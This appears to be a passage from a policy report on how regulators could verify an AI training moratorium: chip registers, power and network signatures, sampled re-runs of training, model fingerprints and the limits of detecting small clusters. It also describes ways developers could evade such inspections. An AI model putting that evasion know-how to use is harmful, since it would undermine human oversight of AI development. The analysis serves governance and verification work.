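A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register, records of each transfer and identity checks on buyers. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need.

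Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house only 15%, though it had looked only for large sites. A complete register would help a regulator ensure that every large cluster was under inspection, but the regulator could not tell from it what the chips were doing.

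Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checks in eight proposals into three groups: those that keep monitored chips within the rules, those that bring new chips under monitoring and those that find hidden chips. Hidden chips worry them most, but for maintenance the harder problem may be keeping monitored chips within the rules, because a developer could do legal and illegal retraining in the same building. They are fairly confident that monitored chips can be kept within the rules, partly because inspectors could shut down a whole facility as a last resort, but a shutdown would also stop the maintenance that the exemption is meant to allow.

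Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. During pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same update. They repeatedly calculate and exchange corrections, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular, and their power use tends to rise and fall together. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups on separate conversations, and their load varies over the day with customer demand. Sensors on the cables and power supply could detect these patterns without reading anyone's data.

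Four of the eight proposals in the survey include external measurements of this kind. Four include devices built into the chips that could record or limit what the chips do, and five would restrict the speed of connections between chips. These measures are mostly still plans. Koopmanschap and Barten describe solutions for monitored sites as proposed but not yet finalised, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say that mechanisms that require hardware changes are among the least ready.

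### Why reinforcement learning resembles ordinary service

Reinforcement learning is much harder to recognise than pre-training because the model has to write its own attempts. Generation accounts for only two of the eight operations per weight for each token, but it takes much longer per operation. If chips reach 40% of their rated speed during updates and 4% during generation, the share of the time that they spend generating is:

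(2 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.04 + 6 ÷ 0.4) = 50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%

For about three-quarters of the run, the chips do the same kind of work as when serving customers. A developer may also use separate groups of chips for generation and updates, so one group only generates text.

The generating chips, however, need new weights. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. If the imaginary model with 100 billion weights did the same, and each update sent a full 200-gigabyte copy to the generating chips, the copies would total about 2 million gigabytes. A commercial service normally loads its weights and keeps them until the next release. Without reading any conversations, a monitor could count how often the weights change. This signal would be fainter with some training methods than others, so an inspector could not rely on it alone.

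Customers' requests also come from outside the data centre, and most developers charge for them or at least count them. If a developer declares that a cluster spent the month serving customers, the amount of text the cluster generated should roughly match what customers received. The same comparison could help enforce an all-inference pause. The comparison would be harder if the company's own staff were among the model's heaviest users.

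Evaluation is the hardest activity to check, because it has no outside customers and looks the same as reinforcement learning until someone updates the weights. An inspector can confirm that a test left the weights unchanged, but the developer might train on the test records weeks later. Rules could require developers to keep those records from the training team and to run evaluations at declared times on declared chips.

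### Repeating samples of training

An inspector could check a developer's description of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer would save a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between copies. The inspector would choose an interval, start from the earlier copy, repeat the training and compare the result with the later copy. The two would rarely match exactly, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the inspector would have to allow for small differences.

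Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model would write different attempts if the training were rerun. The inspector would have to reuse the recorded attempts, then test both whether the saved weights were likely to produce them and whether the declared grader gives them the recorded scores. The second test checks the purpose of the training, because it would reveal a developer that had declared a grader for honesty but rewarded success at programming.

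Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has misdescribed 50 of them. An inspector who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one misdescribed interval, using 6% of the original compute. If only one interval were misdescribed, the chance would be 6%. The inspector should therefore also examine any interval in which the weights changed unusually fast or the test scores jumped.

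Three of the eight proposals would check declared work by repeating it. Four include cryptographic proofs of training, which are meant to confirm what a developer ran without exposing its data. Neither method can detect a run the developer never declared.

### Matching each version to an approval

A regulator would record a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each model version it approved or received notice of, then compare it with the fingerprint of the file that the developer's servers load. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Software companies already use these fingerprints to check downloads.

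A match confirms that the server has the right file, but not that the public service uses it. Inspectors could test this by sending ordinary requests to the service and running the same requests on the approved copy. Models usually generate text partly at random, so inspectors would need to compare many answers from each to tell whether they came from the same model.

The register should cover everything that affects a model's answers, including filters, system prompts and small sets of added weights such as LoRA adapters. A quantised copy has a different fingerprint from the original, so the developer would have to register it separately. The register should also include versions that only the developer's staff use.

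A new fingerprint shows that someone has changed the model, but not whether the change was a repair. It is useful because the developer must then produce a notice, test results and a ledger entry for that exact version. The regulator can identify versions that lack them without judging capability or motive.

### Trade secrets and useful methods

Inspectors who see enough to judge a training run may also learn how to copy it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether findings depended on the redacted material.

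This reason would be stronger under a moratorium, because a better training method lets everyone who learns it get more capability from the same compute. But redactions make it harder for others to check the conclusions. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the figure falls below 50% if Anthropic increased its research compute to match the help it was getting from AI.

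Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective research labour, progress rises by 46%. If the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute, which would also make the published allocation figures more useful. Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence are unlikely to be able to settle the disagreement.

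A regulator could see everything and publish only its conclusions. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises, using machines that both sides had examined, and take out only a fingerprint, a compute total or a pass mark. They should also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. These precautions would slow inspections, and giving more people access to the weights would still increase the risk of theft.

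The problem is worse between rival governments. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, and would let the United States and China each do their own checks. A foreign inspector might receive power readings and fingerprints but not training data or graders. That could be enough to confirm that a country had stopped large training runs, but not that each repair had a legitimate purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the two countries would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

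### Runs too small to detect

Methods for finding hidden data centres fail on sites that are still far larger than an ordinary repair needs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One image classifier found every site above that power level in its sample and missed all four below it. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

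Sixteen H100s would draw only about 16 kilowatts at the same rate. The treaty draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, although the cluster could finish a substantial reinforcement learning run in two weeks. Lowering the monitoring threshold would bring many universities and small companies under inspection without making hidden clusters easier to find.

Controlling the weights would be more practical for models that a company keeps private, though it would not work for open-weight models. Nobody can retrain a private model without a copy of its weights, so the developer should keep them in secure storage that records who takes a copy, when and for which approved job. Inspectors could then look for copies with no matching notice, however few chips the work needed. If an unapproved version reached customers, its fingerprint would reveal it.

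| Limit | Checks that support it | Access they need | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ledgers compared with job records; chip registers; power and network readings; repeated samples of training | Data centre records, sensors on site, saved weights and training data | Some developers' figures and outside estimates exist; most site monitoring is still a proposal |
| Capability | The same tests on the original and retrained versions; fingerprints of every version in use; comparison of public answers with the approved copy | Both sets of weights, the files on the servers and the public service | The tests and the fingerprint technology exist; using them to enforce a moratorium is a proposal |
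| Purpose | Change notices; inspection of data and graders; embedded evaluators; interviews and whistleblowers | Training code, plans, messages, agents' records and staff | Anthropic has begun work with embedded evaluators; six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December |
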